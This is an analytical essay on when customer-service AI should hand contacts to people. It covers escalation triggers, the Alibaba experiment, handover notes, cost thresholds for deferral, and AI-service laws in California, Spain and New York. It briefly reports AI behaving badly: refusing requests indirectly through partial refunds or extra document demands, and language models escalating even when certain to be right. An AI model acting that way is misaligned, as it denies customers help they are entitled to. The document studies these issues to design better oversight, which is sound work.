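**Grant-only authority** lets the AI approve requests but leaves every refusal to a person. If a customer asks for a late fee back and meets the written conditions, the AI refunds it at once. If the customer doesn't meet them, the AI collects the facts and passes the request to a person without giving the customer an answer. Only customers who might be refused have to wait longer, and the person who reviews their request can consider reasons the written conditions don't cover.

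Grant-only authority is harder to apply than it looks, because an AI can refuse a request without saying no. It can offer half the refund, ask for a fourth document or mention that such requests rarely succeed, and the firm has to treat all of these as refusals. Granting a request can also harm someone, as when the AI registers a death on a caller's word and may freeze a living person's account. Grant-only authority therefore suits requests where a mistaken approval costs the firm a modest sum and harms nobody else.

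The person who takes over must also judge each case on its merits. Cigna's claims system nominally had a similar division of work, in which software sped up approvals and doctors signed the refusals, allegedly in about a second each. If advisers receive only cases the AI couldn't approve, each referral starts to look like a recommendation to refuse. A firm could counter this by mixing in some requests that plainly meet the conditions and checking whether advisers approve them.

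Customers' reactions are another reason to leave refusals to people. Bain's *When Bots Say No, Customers Don’t Let Go* (2025) argues that customers refused by an employee may shout and ask for a supervisor but eventually move on, while most won't accept the same answer from a bot and will look for a person to argue with. Bain, a consultancy that advises companies on customer service, cites no experiment for this claim. It does report that US bank and telecoms customers rate complex digital tasks much lower than simple ones, but customers would probably rate disputing a charge lower than ordering cheques even if human staff handled both. The claim is plausible, and a firm could easily test it by having AI deliver some routine refusals and staff deliver others.

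### What should trigger an escalation

| Trigger | Example | How the system can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Request for a person | "Can I talk to someone?" | The customer's words |
| Subject | A death, suspected fraud or a threat to sue | The customer's words, if the customer mentions it |
| Missing facts or procedure | The delivery record won't load, or no written step fits | A failed look-up or no matching procedure |
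| Limit of authority | A refund above the cap, or a request the AI would have to refuse | Program code |
| No progress | A third question about the same point | A counter |
| Frustration or distress | The customer complains about the replies | Software that estimates emotion from wording |
| Doubt | Two policies conflict | The AI's own estimate, or a second model's |

The first four triggers can work before anything has gone wrong. Frustration usually appears after the AI has failed, so it is a poor main trigger. How much doubt should cause an escalation depends on how serious errors are and how much staff time costs. Detecting vulnerability is harder than recognizing when a customer reports a death.

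It helps if the AI records why it stopped. Under the *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed set of rules for joint work by people and AI, an agent that declines to answer gives a reason, such as insufficient evidence, conflicting policies or a limit on its authority. If the same reason appears fifty times in a week, it may show a manager that a policy is unclear.

A firm also has to be strict about what it counts as an escalation. *SCOPE* (2026) counts a reply only if it transfers the customer to a person, opens a ticket that a person will handle, tells the customer that someone will be in touch, or links directly to a live chat with staff. Giving out a phone number or a general support page doesn't count, so a bank whose app answers a bereaved customer with "please call us" has not escalated the case.

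### What happened at Alibaba

Alibaba ran its experiment from 15 to 31 August 2024 with 647 Taobao advisers and 680,676 chats. It randomly chose 302 advisers to supervise the AI while they kept handling their other chats. They could watch the AI's chats and take over at any time, and they remained responsible for the outcome. The other 345 advisers handled all their chats without the AI. Only 5.8% of chats were of a type the AI could take.

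Wang and colleagues compared how the two groups' results changed from the first half of August. In the eligible chats, duration fell by a reported 16.8% and ratings fell by 0.412 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back with the same problem within seven days rose by an estimated 2.3 percentage points, but this change was not statistically significant when the researchers analysed the data by day. When they analysed it by hour, they found a significant rise of 2.5 points.

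Ratings of the supervising advisers' other chats rose by 0.091 points, apparently because the advisers had more attention to spare. They switched away from these chats slightly less often and spent about six seconds less per chat on other things. Pay may also have helped, because advisers earned a quality bonus on these chats, while their pay for the eligible chats seems to have depended only on the number of chats.

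There were about sixteen other chats for each eligible one, so the small gain in those chats cancelled out the larger loss in the eligible ones. Across all chats, service was about 3% faster and ratings did not change significantly. A manager looking only at the overall average would have missed that customers who met the AI were clearly less happy.

The researchers then sorted 11,069 of the AI's chats into sets by how they went, and compared each set with similar chats that an adviser in the other group had handled from start to finish.

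| How the chat went | Share of the AI's chats | Duration | Rating | Repeat contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation: the monitor detected a request beyond the AI's abilities | 44.1% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Emotional escalation: the monitor detected frustration or doubts about the service | 8.6% | +50% | −0.928 | +6.0 percentage points |
| The adviser chose to take over | 12.3% | +10% | −0.524 | −3.2 percentage points (weak evidence) |
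| No escalation | 35.0% | −48% | −0.858 | No clear change |

The durations here differ from the published ones because Wang and colleagues read differences in logarithms directly as percentages. This matters little for small effects, and the 16.8% above becomes 15.5%. For chats with no escalation, they report a fall of 64.6%, but a difference of −0.646 in logarithms means the chats lasted e^(−0.646) ≈ 0.52 times as long, a fall of 48%.

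In technical escalations, the AI detected that it couldn't handle the request and an adviser stepped in. Customers were about as satisfied as if a person had helped them throughout, though it took longer.

When each group's fall in ratings is weighted by its share of chats, about two-thirds of the total loss came from chats that nobody escalated. Customers in these chats came back no more often than others, so the AI seems to have solved their problems about as well as an adviser would have. Wang and colleagues suspect that customers disliked how it communicated. University of Alberta's *Service bots turn off customers* (2023) describes research by Noah Castelo in which people disliked service bots even when the bots worked as well as staff. The dissatisfied customers in unescalated chats gave neither the monitor nor the adviser a reason to step in, so better triggers for anger would not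 have found them.

#### Why late takeovers failed

Emotional escalations tended to come late in the chat, after the customer's frustration had built up. The published averages suggest that they came after nearly seven exchanges with the AI, compared with about three for technical escalations.

Advisers also tried less hard after an emotional escalation. They sent 8.9 messages on average, against 10.0 after a technical one, and a language model rated their questions as less often useful and their solutions as weaker. They showed about as much empathy. Wang and colleagues think that advisers put less effort into customers they don't expect to win back. That may be right, but one message fewer in ten is a small difference and seems unlikely to explain most of a fall of nearly a full point. The customers had already wasted time and lost patience before the adviser arrived.

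Chats in which the adviser chose to step in went better than the emotional escalations, and these takeovers came earlier. The difference in repeat contacts, about nine percentage points, is too large to be due to chance, though the difference in ratings could be. Advisers may have chosen the chats they thought they could rescue, so the comparison doesn't prove that stepping in sooner would have helped in the others.

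The researchers' matching method causes a further problem. They paired chats on factors such as the type of problem, the adviser's record, and the mood and urgency of the customer's first message, but they grouped the AI's chats by what happened later. A chat counted as an emotional escalation because the customer became frustrated, while its paired chat only had to start the same way. Many customers in the paired chats presumably stayed calm, so some of the 0.928-point fall would have appeared even if the AI had done nothing wrong. For chats with no escalation, the bias probably runs the other way, since these went smoothly, but their ratings still fell. The overall fall of 0.412 points comes from the random assignment and doesn't have this weakness.

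#### How far the results apply today

The experiment lasted 17 days, only about one customer in six left a rating, and the AI was a 2024 system that handled standard shopping problems. Newer systems do better. Nubank's agents, built on GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, had satisfaction scores 1 to 10 points below those of expert staff in four areas, including card delivery and credit limits. In debt management, the most sensitive of the five areas, the gap was 23.6 points.

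Even these gaps may make the AI look better than it is, because the two scores come from different contacts. Staff get the cases the AI couldn't finish and the customers it has annoyed. Gupta and colleagues note that a firm can raise satisfaction by sending hard cases and frustrated customers straight to people.

### What the AI must pass on

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists five things an AI should hand over: the original request word for word, what it has done and tried, why it stopped, the information needed to carry on from the same point, and suggested next steps, labelled as suggestions. In customer service, the adviser also needs to know what the AI has told the customer, because the firm may have to honour or correct it.

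For the widow who writes to her husband's bank at night, a useful handover note might read:

> She asked how to keep the electricity on, because the bill is paid from her husband's account. She says he died on Tuesday, and we have no death certificate yet. Her identity has been checked. I told her that the joint account stays open. I have not blocked anything or checked for extra cardholders. She would like a call after ten.

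The note separates what she said from what the bank has confirmed, and the line about extra cardholders may prevent her card from being declined in a shop. If a summary left out the unfinished check, a reader might not notice that anything was missing.

Customers shouldn't have to repeat their story when a person takes over. Repeating it wastes their time, and someone who has just described a death or a violent partner may find it painful to start over and may leave out a detail the second time. But AI summaries can be wrong, and an adviser who trusts one completely may act on the mistake. The adviser can read the summary first and then briefly check the main facts with the customer: "I'm sorry about your husband. I understand you're worried about the electricity bill. Is that right?"

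Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026) make the general point in *Understanding-First AI Engineering* that delivering records doesn't show that the recipient has understood them. They suggest asking the people who take over to explain the situation and say what is unresolved. Doing this for every chat would be slow, but a firm could do it for a sample of chats.

Someone must be responsible for the customer during the transfer. In *CHAP*'s shift-change example, tasks move to a colleague only after the colleague has accepted them. If a firm used the same rule for AI, the manager of the AI service would stay responsible until an adviser accepted the case, so someone would still be responsible for the customer if the connection dropped.

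A full transfer isn't always necessary. *CHAP* also lets an AI ask staff a quick question while it keeps talking with the customer, for example when someone with two orders asks to cancel "the order". If nobody replies in time, the AI uses a default answer. For anything hard to undo, such as blocking an account, the default should be to wait.

### Transfers into a full queue

A good handover note doesn't help much if no employee is free to read it. Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2026), in *Customer Service Operations*, distinguish a warm transfer, in which the first employee explains the case to the next one before leaving, from a cold transfer, which puts the customer in the next queue without any context. The people they surveyed preferred warm transfers even when they meant a longer wait. The researchers' mathematical model assumes that chatbots can only make cold transfers, but this assumption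 is out of date because systems such as Nubank's pass on the whole conversation.

Efficiency can also work against customers with sensitive problems. In the model, when front-line staff have a waiting room of limited size, a nearly optimal rule is to pass customers on to an expert once the room is half full. This is reasonable for password problems, but a bereaved customer could be transferred halfway through her story because of the number of people waiting behind her.

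When an AI transfers a customer to a person and the queue is long, it should say how long the wait is, offer a call at a fixed time and keep the customer's place. While the customer waits, it can still help with harmless tasks, such as explaining which documents they will need. Some laws also limit how long customers may wait for a person.

### Why customers avoid the first stage

Many people try to get past the bot before it has said anything useful. Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025), in *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, studied this as a choice between two routes. Customers can queue for a person who will certainly solve the problem, or start at once with a bot that may fail and leave them to queue anyway. If the bot succeeds with probability p, the expected times are:

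Person first: queue + person

Bot first: bot + (1 − p) × (queue + person)

When each stage takes 20 seconds, the person-first route takes 40 seconds. Starting with the bot also takes 40 seconds if the bot succeeds half the time, and 30 seconds if it succeeds three-quarters of the time.

In the first experiment, 597 people made 33 choices like this and then had to sit through three of them. They chose the bot much less often than they would have if they had only wanted to save time. Kagan and colleagues call this gatekeeper aversion and trace it to people's dislike of being passed from one stage to another and of not knowing how long the whole process will take. The word "chatbot" mattered less. When the two routes differed only in the label on the first stage, 49 of 100 people chose the human one. The label put people off only when the waits were longer. The journal version, *Why Are Customers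 Averse to Service Chatbots?*, also reports that people used the bot less when the stakes were higher.

Avoiding the bot can also be sensible. Kagan and colleagues asked 400 people about a recent service contact and found that chatbots had solved the problem in 34–42% of cases, compared with 79–87% for staff. At a 38% success rate, the bot-first route in the example takes about 45 seconds, so a customer in a hurry would do better to go straight to the queue.

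The researchers tested some inexpensive remedies. Telling people the average time for each route made them more willing to use the bot when waits were long, and having the bot admit when it couldn't help made them more willing when waits were short. In simulations, moving customers up the queue after the bot had failed them cut the staff needed by up to 15%. This last remedy also seems the fairest for sensitive contacts, because customers don't have to wait longer just because the firm chose to try AI first. But the participants had only a minute or two of their time at stake, so the experiments can't show how people behave when they are grieving or afraid of losing their home.

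### Whether a sensitive contact should start with a person

The closest to a direct test is a debt collection study, *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025). A Chinese lender randomly assigned some borrowers with late payments to AI callers for the first five days and to people after that, and others to people throughout. By day 5, the AI had collected less than people had, and the gap was 12% of the overdue amount. Once people took over, the gap shrank to 2% on day 10 and 0.8% on day 30, but barely narrowed over the following 11 months. Borrowers who had first heard from AI were also 1 to 2 percentage points more likely to miss each of their next 12 payments. When an inexperienced employee made the first call instead, the effect wore off within days.

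So a person who takes over can repair most of the damage, but perhaps not all of it. The study is only loosely comparable to sensitive customer service, because the AI dates from around 2021, the lender was calling the borrowers, and the researchers measured repayment, not the borrowers' welfare. A borrower who felt less pressure to pay may have been better off.

The Alibaba results suggest the same thing. The AI's large time saving came from chats that never needed a person, while every kind of escalated chat took longer than if an adviser had handled it from the start. Even for standard shopping problems, 65% of the AI's chats ended up with an adviser. A sensitive contact is more likely to need an adviser than one about a lost parcel, so it is more likely to take longer when the AI handles it first. The monitor also detected frustration late and missed customers who were quietly unhappy,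 so it may miss a grieving customer who thanks the AI politely.

When the firm can tell from the first message that a contact is sensitive, it should send the customer straight to a person, who can use a copilot to find the relevant accounts and procedure. Bain recommends much the same for complex or high-stakes problems, with a bot briefly asking what the problem is and then transferring the customer immediately. If the customer states the sensitive fact later in the conversation, the AI should escalate right away, without waiting for signs of distress.

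The main objection is that a person may not be available. A customer whose card has been stolen is better off with an AI that blocks it immediately than with an adviser who answers in forty minutes. Some customers may also find it easier to type an embarrassing fact to software than to tell a stranger. The evidence is also indirect, because the Alibaba and Nubank tests didn't examine bereaved or vulnerable customers separately. These are good reasons to let the AI take urgent steps that the firm can easily reverse, and to let customers choose the AI, but they don't justify making everyone go through it first.

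The widow who writes at two in the morning would still get an answer at once. The AI could tell her that nothing will change on the accounts overnight, ask what worries her most, and book a call for ten o'clock with an adviser who will have read what she wrote.

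## Weighing staff time against the cost of errors

A firm pays for an adviser's time on every contact, but the AI's mistakes cost money only when they happen. Whether the adviser is worth paying for depends on how many mistakes he or she prevents and how much harm each would have done. The firm can work this out for a whole type of contact, such as address changes, or for one case at a time. The arithmetic is easy, but it is much harder to decide what counts as a loss and whose losses to include.

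### The break-even loss for a type of contact

Let e_A be the share of contacts that an autopilot gets wrong, e_C the share that still go wrong with a copilot, L the average loss from an error, and w the cost of the staff time a copilot needs. The expected costs per contact are:

Autopilot: e_A × L

Copilot: w + e_C × L

The copilot is cheaper when the errors it prevents are worth more than the staff time, which means when:

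L > w ÷ (e_A − e_C)

Suppose staff time costs £4 per contact, AI alone makes an error in 3% of contacts, and advisers with a copilot make an error in 1%. (These figures and the losses below are illustrative.) Over 100 contacts, the firm spends £400 on staff time to prevent two errors, so the break-even loss is £200 per error.

| Type of contact | Loss per error | Autopilot, per contact | Copilot, per contact |
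|---|---|---|---|
| Address change | £20 | £0.60 | £4.20 |
| Estate account that the bank may freeze wrongly | £2,000 | £60 | £24 |

The firm would spend £4 on staff time to avoid an expected loss of 40p on an address change, or £40 on the estate account.

L is an average over all errors, so it has to include rare, large losses. If one wrong address in a hundred lets a fraudster intercept a card and spend £5,000, the average loss rises from £20 to about £70. That is still below £200, but a bank that left out the fraud would underestimate its average loss by more than two-thirds.

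The result depends heavily on how many errors staff catch. If advisers leave 2.5% of contacts wrong instead of 1%, the break-even loss rises from £200 to £800. If they err as often as AI does alone, e_A − e_C is zero, and no loss is large enough to justify the copilot on this ground. The common argument that a decision is too important to leave to AI therefore depends on the person preventing errors.

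Better AI can put a firm in this position. For the adviser in the earlier example, who corrects most wrong drafts but spoils a few right ones, the break-even loss is about £364 when AI gets 5% of drafts wrong. The newer model gets 1% wrong, so the adviser adds more errors than they remove, and the copilot costs more at any value of L. A firm therefore needs to measure e_C with its own staff, and again when it changes the model.

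The formula also assumes that AI costs the same in both modes, which may not be true. IT-Online's *Humans will be more cost-effective than GenAI for CX* (2026) reports a forecast by the consultancy Gartner that generative AI will cost more than $3 per resolved contact by 2030, which is more than many offshore advisers cost. If computing costs £1 more per contact for an autopilot than for a copilot, the copilot's extra cost falls from £4 to £3, and the break-even loss falls to £150.

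### When to escalate a single case

Contacts of the same type can differ a lot. For example, one estate may have a single account and a clear death certificate, while another involves two people with the same name. If the AI can estimate the chance p that it is right about a particular case, the firm can send only the doubtful cases to staff.

Let c_w be the cost of a wrong decision and c_l the cost of the labour if a person takes the case. If AI acts, the expected loss is (1 − p) × c_w. If it escalates to a person who is always right, the cost is c_l. Escalating is cheaper when:

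p < 1 − c_l ÷ c_w

With labour at £4, the confidence threshold is 80% for the address change and 99.8% for the estate account. At 95% confidence, the AI should therefore change the address itself but pass the estate case to a person.

People make mistakes too. If e_H is the chance that the person gets the case wrong, escalating costs c_l + e_H × c_w, and the rule becomes:

p < 1 − e_H − c_l ÷ c_w

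If staff err 1% of the time, the thresholds drop to 79% and 98.8%. Real error rates can be much higher. The National Audit Office's *Customer service* (2024) reports that HM Revenue & Customs, the UK tax authority, found in its own audits that advisers had not fully followed procedures in 34% of sampled calls and letters. Many of those lapses presumably harmed nobody. But if advisers made a costly error in even 5% of estate cases, the threshold would be 94.8%, so AI should keep a case it is 95% sure about.

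Applying the break-even formula to each case instead of to the average can save a lot of money. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 estate contacts, AI errs 3% of the time overall, but 900 contacts are easy (0.5% errors) and 100 are hard (25.5% errors). Using an autopilot for all of them costs £60,000, and using a copilot for all of them costs £24,000. Escalating only the 100 hard cases costs £11,400: £9,000 for AI's errors in the easy cases, £2,000 for staff errors in the hard ones and £400 for labour. The saving would shrink if staff, like AI, made most of their mistakes in the hard cases, and it would disappear if AI couldn't tell which cases were hard.

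### From rejection to learning to defer

Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gave an optimal rule for when a pattern recognition system should reject an input instead of classifying it, and described how errors fall as rejections rise. In *Learning with Rejection*, Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri mention the cost of sending a caller to a customer representative as one example of a rejection cost. They also point out that on a yes-or-no question, asking a person is never worthwhile if it costs more than half as much as an error, because a random guess is wrong only half the time.

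Chow's approach gives every rejection the same penalty, regardless of how well the case is handled afterward. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) replaced this with learning to defer, in which a model takes account of how well the person is likely to handle the case. They imagine a model that often misses an unusual, unpigmented form of melanoma. If the doctor misses even more of these cases, the patient is better off with the model's answer. Similarly, if staff are biased against some group, passing them more of that group's cases makes the whole system less fair.

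Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved that when only errors count, the best policy is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model. Adding a fixed cost for the expert's time gives the corrected threshold above. They also showed why it can be a mistake to train the model first and set the deferral rule afterwards. A simple model trained to handle every customer may serve none of them well, whereas one trained together with the deferral rule can specialize in the cases where the expert is weak.

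Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, reached the same threshold for a small model that can hand its work to a larger one partway through an answer. In his analysis, carrying on has some value because the next step may settle the doubt without a handover. Asking a customer one more question has the same value, but it also uses up the customer's patience, and at Alibaba takeovers went badly once that had run out. Shaikh's main warning is about models that are confidently wrong. He proves that the extra loss from a bad escalation policy has a limit, which depends on how far the model's estimates of its own success are from the truth. He concludes that improving those estimates matters more than refining the escalation rule.

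### Whether language models escalate at the right point

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, tested how eight language models choose whether to act on each of their predictions or escalate to a person. The models predicted real outcomes or human decisions in five datasets: whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, which of two films someone would prefer, and whom a self-driving car should save in an accident.

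In most runs, the researchers also gave the model an accuracy signal, such as a statement that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. They varied this signal to find the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time, which they call its implicit threshold. They reported the driving dilemmas separately because ethical dilemmas are not a typical task for an AI agent.

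The thresholds ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for two models, whose fitted lines implied that they would escalate more than half the time even if they were certain to be right. By the formula above, a 53% threshold makes sense if an error costs about twice as much as a person's time. GPT-5-nano, a smaller model from the same family, had a 91% threshold, which makes sense if an error costs eleven times as much. In the estate example, an error costs 500 times as much. Neither size nor model family predicted the threshold, so a firm that switches models may change its escalation rate without meaning to.

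The models also estimated their own accuracy poorly. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred each model's confidence from how often it escalated without the signal, and found overconfidence in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). GPT-5-mini's estimate was as much as 38 points too low in some conditions (on loans) and 27 points too high in others (on toxic comments), although on average it behaved as if it were right 80% of the time and was right 78% of the time.

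The researchers then told two of the models that an error carried four times the penalty of escalating. At that ratio, a model should escalate when its answer is less than 75% likely to be right. The researchers measured how often each model chose the option with the lower expected penalty.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Told the costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
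| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Told the costs, with more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Fine-tuning worked better still. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that took the accuracy from the signal, multiplied the error rate by the cost ratio and compared the result with the cost of escalating. The model then made the right choice almost every time, even on the film data, which it had not seen in training. Without the signal, it was right only about 84% of the time, and 48–68% of the time when an error cost four times as much as escalating. It still did the calculation correctly, but it made up the accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%.

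So the training taught the model to use an accuracy figure it was given, but didn't help it estimate one itself. In a live service, nobody can tell the AI how likely it is to be right about this particular widow's accounts. The models tested were also small or older and answered yes-or-no questions with fixed costs, and current models may well do better. A firm can avoid relying on a model for the arithmetic by measuring accuracy on past cases of each kind and having ordinary code compare the result with the threshold.

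Another option is to train a second, simpler model to predict when the first is wrong. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) tests this in content moderation, which means deciding which posts and videos break a platform's rules. The predictor uses the probabilities behind the language model's answer, the model's stated confidence, and whether the model flags the evidence or the policy as unclear. In one test with GPT-4o-mini, this cut escalations from 331 under the best simpler method to 148, and the reported cost fell from $132 to $38.

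Those dollar figures understate the cost of escalation. Never escalating cost $127 for 150 errors, or about 85 cents each, and Bachar and colleagues set the cost of a review at 0.64 of the cost of an error. The 148 reviews alone therefore cost about $80, more than the reported total. The total is too low because their formula counts the saving from each error a reviewer catches twice. Counting it once gives about $123 for the new method and $219 for the simpler one. Better targeting therefore saved about $96 compared with the simpler method but only about $4 compared with leaving everything to AI, and the simpler method cost much more than never escalating.

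### What the calculation can miss

**The loss may fall on someone other than the bank.** Suppose a wrongly frozen estate account causes a £2,000 loss, of which the family bears £1,900 in missed payments and days without money, and the bank bears £100. If the bank counts only its own costs, the autopilot costs £3 per contact and the copilot £5. Choosing the autopilot saves the bank £2 per contact but adds £38 to the family's expected losses.

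HMRC made this kind of trade without advanced AI when it cut thousands of staff, expecting automated phone lines and online services to reduce calls. Demand for phone advice did not fall. The National Audit Office's *The quality of service for personal taxpayers* (2016) valued callers' time at £17 an hour and estimated that between 2012–13 and 2015–16 customers' costs rose by £4 for every £1 HMRC saved on answering calls. It recommended that HMRC set targets that balance its own costs against those of its customers.

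Bachar and colleagues' figures show how easily this happens in an escalation rule. They priced a moderation error as the business lost when customers leave because of it. The harm to someone who receives a threat that the system failed to remove therefore counts only if a customer leaves as a result. A review costs 0.64 times as much as an error, so the basic formula gives a threshold of 36%, which means AI should act even on some decisions that are probably wrong. Firms do bear part of the loss through compensation, fines and lost customers, but a bereaved family can't easily move a frozen account to another bank.

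Some harms also have no obvious price, such as humiliating a grieving customer or revealing someone's new address to a violent former partner. Managers can instead use the formula to find the cost per error at which the two designs break even, which is £200 with the figures above. They then only have to decide whether exposing an address is worse than losing £200, and it plainly is. Refusing to price such harms doesn't avoid the question, because a firm that chooses an autopilot is implicitly treating each error as costing less than £200.

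A formula that weighs staff time saved against the expected cost of errors treats a hundred losses of £20 as equal to one loss of £2,000, although the larger loss may leave a family unable to pay its rent while the smaller ones are a nuisance. It also allows a large enough saving to justify any harm. A firm may reasonably decide that some actions, such as telling a caller where another customer lives, should be left to a person or prohibited outright, regardless of the formula's result.

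**A low overall error rate can conceal a much higher rate in a small group of customers.** Suppose AI errs in 2% of contacts from most customers but 22% of contacts from the 5% who have, for example, an interpreter or a court-appointed representative. The overall rate is still 3%. If an error costs £150, an autopilot for everyone looks better on average. But if a copilot cuts the small group's error rate to 1%, it is worth using for them whenever an error costs more than about £19, so those customers should clearly have one.

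Escalating by confidence doesn't reliably fix this. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that letting a model abstain when its confidence is low generally raises average accuracy but can widen the gaps between groups, so the system seems to work well unless someone checks each group separately. Abstaining can still work well if the model was already equally accurate for every group. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) adds that uncertainty tends to be concentrated in groups that are rare in the model's data. In customer service, members of those groups would then wait for a person more often than other customers, and when the model was wrongly confident about them, they would get an incorrect response immediately.

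**Waiting for a person also harms customers.** Callers to HMRC spent 7.0 million hours on hold in 2022–23, according to the National Audit Office, and those who got through the following year waited nearly 23 minutes on average. If a caller's time is worth £17 an hour, a 23-minute wait costs them about £6.50, more than the £4 of staff time in the example. Adding this to the cost of the copilot raises the break-even loss from £200 to about £526.

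Counting the customer's interests therefore doesn't always favour involving a person. For a simple request, most customers would be better off with an immediate answer that is slightly more likely to be wrong. The £17 is an average value of time, and a family that can't buy food until the bank releases some money loses far more than a day's wages from a day's delay. For them, the calculation should compare the harm from the AI's possible errors with the harm from the wait.

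### When staff are scarce

So far, we have assumed that each escalation has a fixed cost. When there is a queue, an escalation also delays everyone who joins behind it. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, criticise the common use of fixed thresholds because the numbers of cases and reviewers vary during the day. They propose escalating a case only if the loss a reviewer would prevent is greater than the loss caused by the extra delay, which they estimate from the number of cases already waiting.

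Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, build this into the threshold. In place of the labour cost they put M, the labour cost plus the expected cost of the delay to later cases:

p < 1 − M ÷ c_w

Suppose a review takes six minutes and costs £4, and 20 more customers will join the queue before it clears. Escalating one more case adds two hours to their combined wait. At £17 an hour that costs £34, and adding the £4 review brings M to £38. An address change is then never worth escalating, because even a certain error costs only £20. For the estate account, with staff who err 1% of the time, the threshold falls from 98.8% to 97.1%. In a busy period, minor cases should therefore drop out of the queue and nearly all the serious ones should stay.

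The order of the queue matters for the same reason. An address change that AI is 70% sure about has an expected loss of £6, while an estate account it is 97% sure about has an expected loss of £60. A person should review the estate account first, even though AI is more confident about it. Lykouris and Weng likewise warn against simply giving reviewers the most borderline cases.

A threshold that moves with the queue can keep a firm from learning how accurate AI is. In Saketos and colleagues' model, the firm learns whether AI was right only when an expert reviews the case. If a few lucky results make AI look reliable on one kind of case, the system stops escalating those cases, and the firm never discovers that it overestimated AI. The paper proposes assuming that AI's accuracy is at the low end of the plausible range until enough reviews show otherwise. Real firms also hear about errors through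 complaints, but not everyone complains, and a firm with a backlog will be tempted to drop the reviews that would reveal AI's errors.

A firm would also find it hard to defend giving bereaved customers a person on quiet days and AI on busy ones. It can avoid this by reserving some staff for the contacts where errors do the most harm and letting the threshold move only for the rest.

The firm decides how many staff to employ. In the example, an extra hour of an adviser's time costs £40 and clears ten cases, which saves customers further back in the queue up to £340 worth of waiting. If M stays that high week after week, hiring more people is worthwhile, as long as the firm counts its customers' time. In the autumn of 2015, HMRC took on 2,400 extra staff for its taxes helpline. The average wait fell from a peak of 34 minutes in October to about five by January.

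## What the law requires a person to do

The mode with the lowest expected cost isn't always lawful. Hardly any law requires a firm to involve a person in every customer contact, but many provide for one in some contacts. A customer may have a right to ask for a person, or not to have software alone refuse them a loan. A few laws reserve a task for someone with a professional licence. Others let the firm choose the mode but hold it responsible for the result, or require it to tell customers they are talking to AI.

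### Rights to reach a person

California's AB 1609, the Right to Human Customer Service Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers businesses with more than $500 million in annual US revenue. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), requires these businesses to let customers ask for a person with an ordinary command, menu choice or spoken request, on every customer service channel, during business hours. The business must then make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes or give them an appointment within one business day. After customers reach someone, the business must try to keep each further wait under 15 minutes and the total under an hour.

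AI can still answer first, and a firm that misses the 15-minute limit hasn't necessarily broken the law. It meets the good-faith test if it uses commercially reasonable standards designed to achieve compliance. The limit doesn't apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail. The law exempts credit bureaus, phone and water services that comply with the state utility regulator's own rules, and hospitals when they communicate about care, billing or insurance. It identifies Californian customers by their account address, so it is unclear whether it protects a widow who has no account of her own at her husband's bank.

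Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. But National Law Review notes that customers may try to sue under California's unfair competition law, using a breach of AB 1609 as the unlawful act.

Business groups opposed the bill. In their letter *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots* (2026), the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies predicted high compliance costs, and possibly worse service and higher costs for consumers. According to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs*, the Chamber also argued that a fixed time limit would push staff to rush one caller to reach the next, and that handling account problems by phone creates security risks.

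The argument about rushing has some merit, because the law limits waiting but not how many problems go unsolved. But a firm that is short of staff can offer an appointment instead. Legislators had also softened the bill considerably from an earlier draft, which gave firms five minutes and required them to set up a complaints process for customers who couldn't reach anyone.

Even 15 minutes is longer than many customers want to wait. *Customer service chatbots* (2026), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, cites a company's survey of 594 consumers. In the survey, 81% said they would rather wait at least a minute for a person than deal with an AI assistant immediately, but only 16% of that group said they would wait 11 minutes or more.

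Spain has a stricter rule. Its customer service law, Ley 10/2025 (BOE, 2025), bans firms from using automated systems as the only form of customer service. Customers can ask for a person at any moment, and the person must reply in real time. The law sets a target of three minutes for 95% of these requests, but it says they must be answered within that time "on average", so it isn't clear whether a few long waits among the 95% would matter. A dissatisfied customer can also ask for a supervisor, who must take over during the same call or get in touch the same working day.

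The Spanish law applies to energy, water, transport, post, telecoms and finance, and to larger firms in other industries. For banks and insurers, the financial sector's own rules take precedence, and the new law covers only what those rules do not. Firms have until 28 December 2026 to comply, according to KPMG (2026).

A modest increase in staff can cut waits to a fifth of their length. Suppose 60 customers an hour ask for a person and each conversation takes six minutes on average. In the standard queueing model, which assumes that calls arrive at random and vary in length and that no caller gives up waiting, seven advisers can answer about 95% of customers within 15 minutes, and nine can do so within three.

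New York City's consumer protection agency proposed a rule on 20 October 2026 that would require firms to offer a single-step transfer to a person, such as a button or voice command. The city would presume that a firm without the required route to a person was acting deceptively unless the firm proved otherwise, according to National Law Review's *New York City Proposes Sweeping Rules for Automated Customer Service Systems*. If nobody is free or the queue is unreasonably long, the firm could instead tell the customer how to get help later, for example by phone or email. This is looser than the standard in *SCOPE*, which doesn't count giving out a phone number as an escalation.

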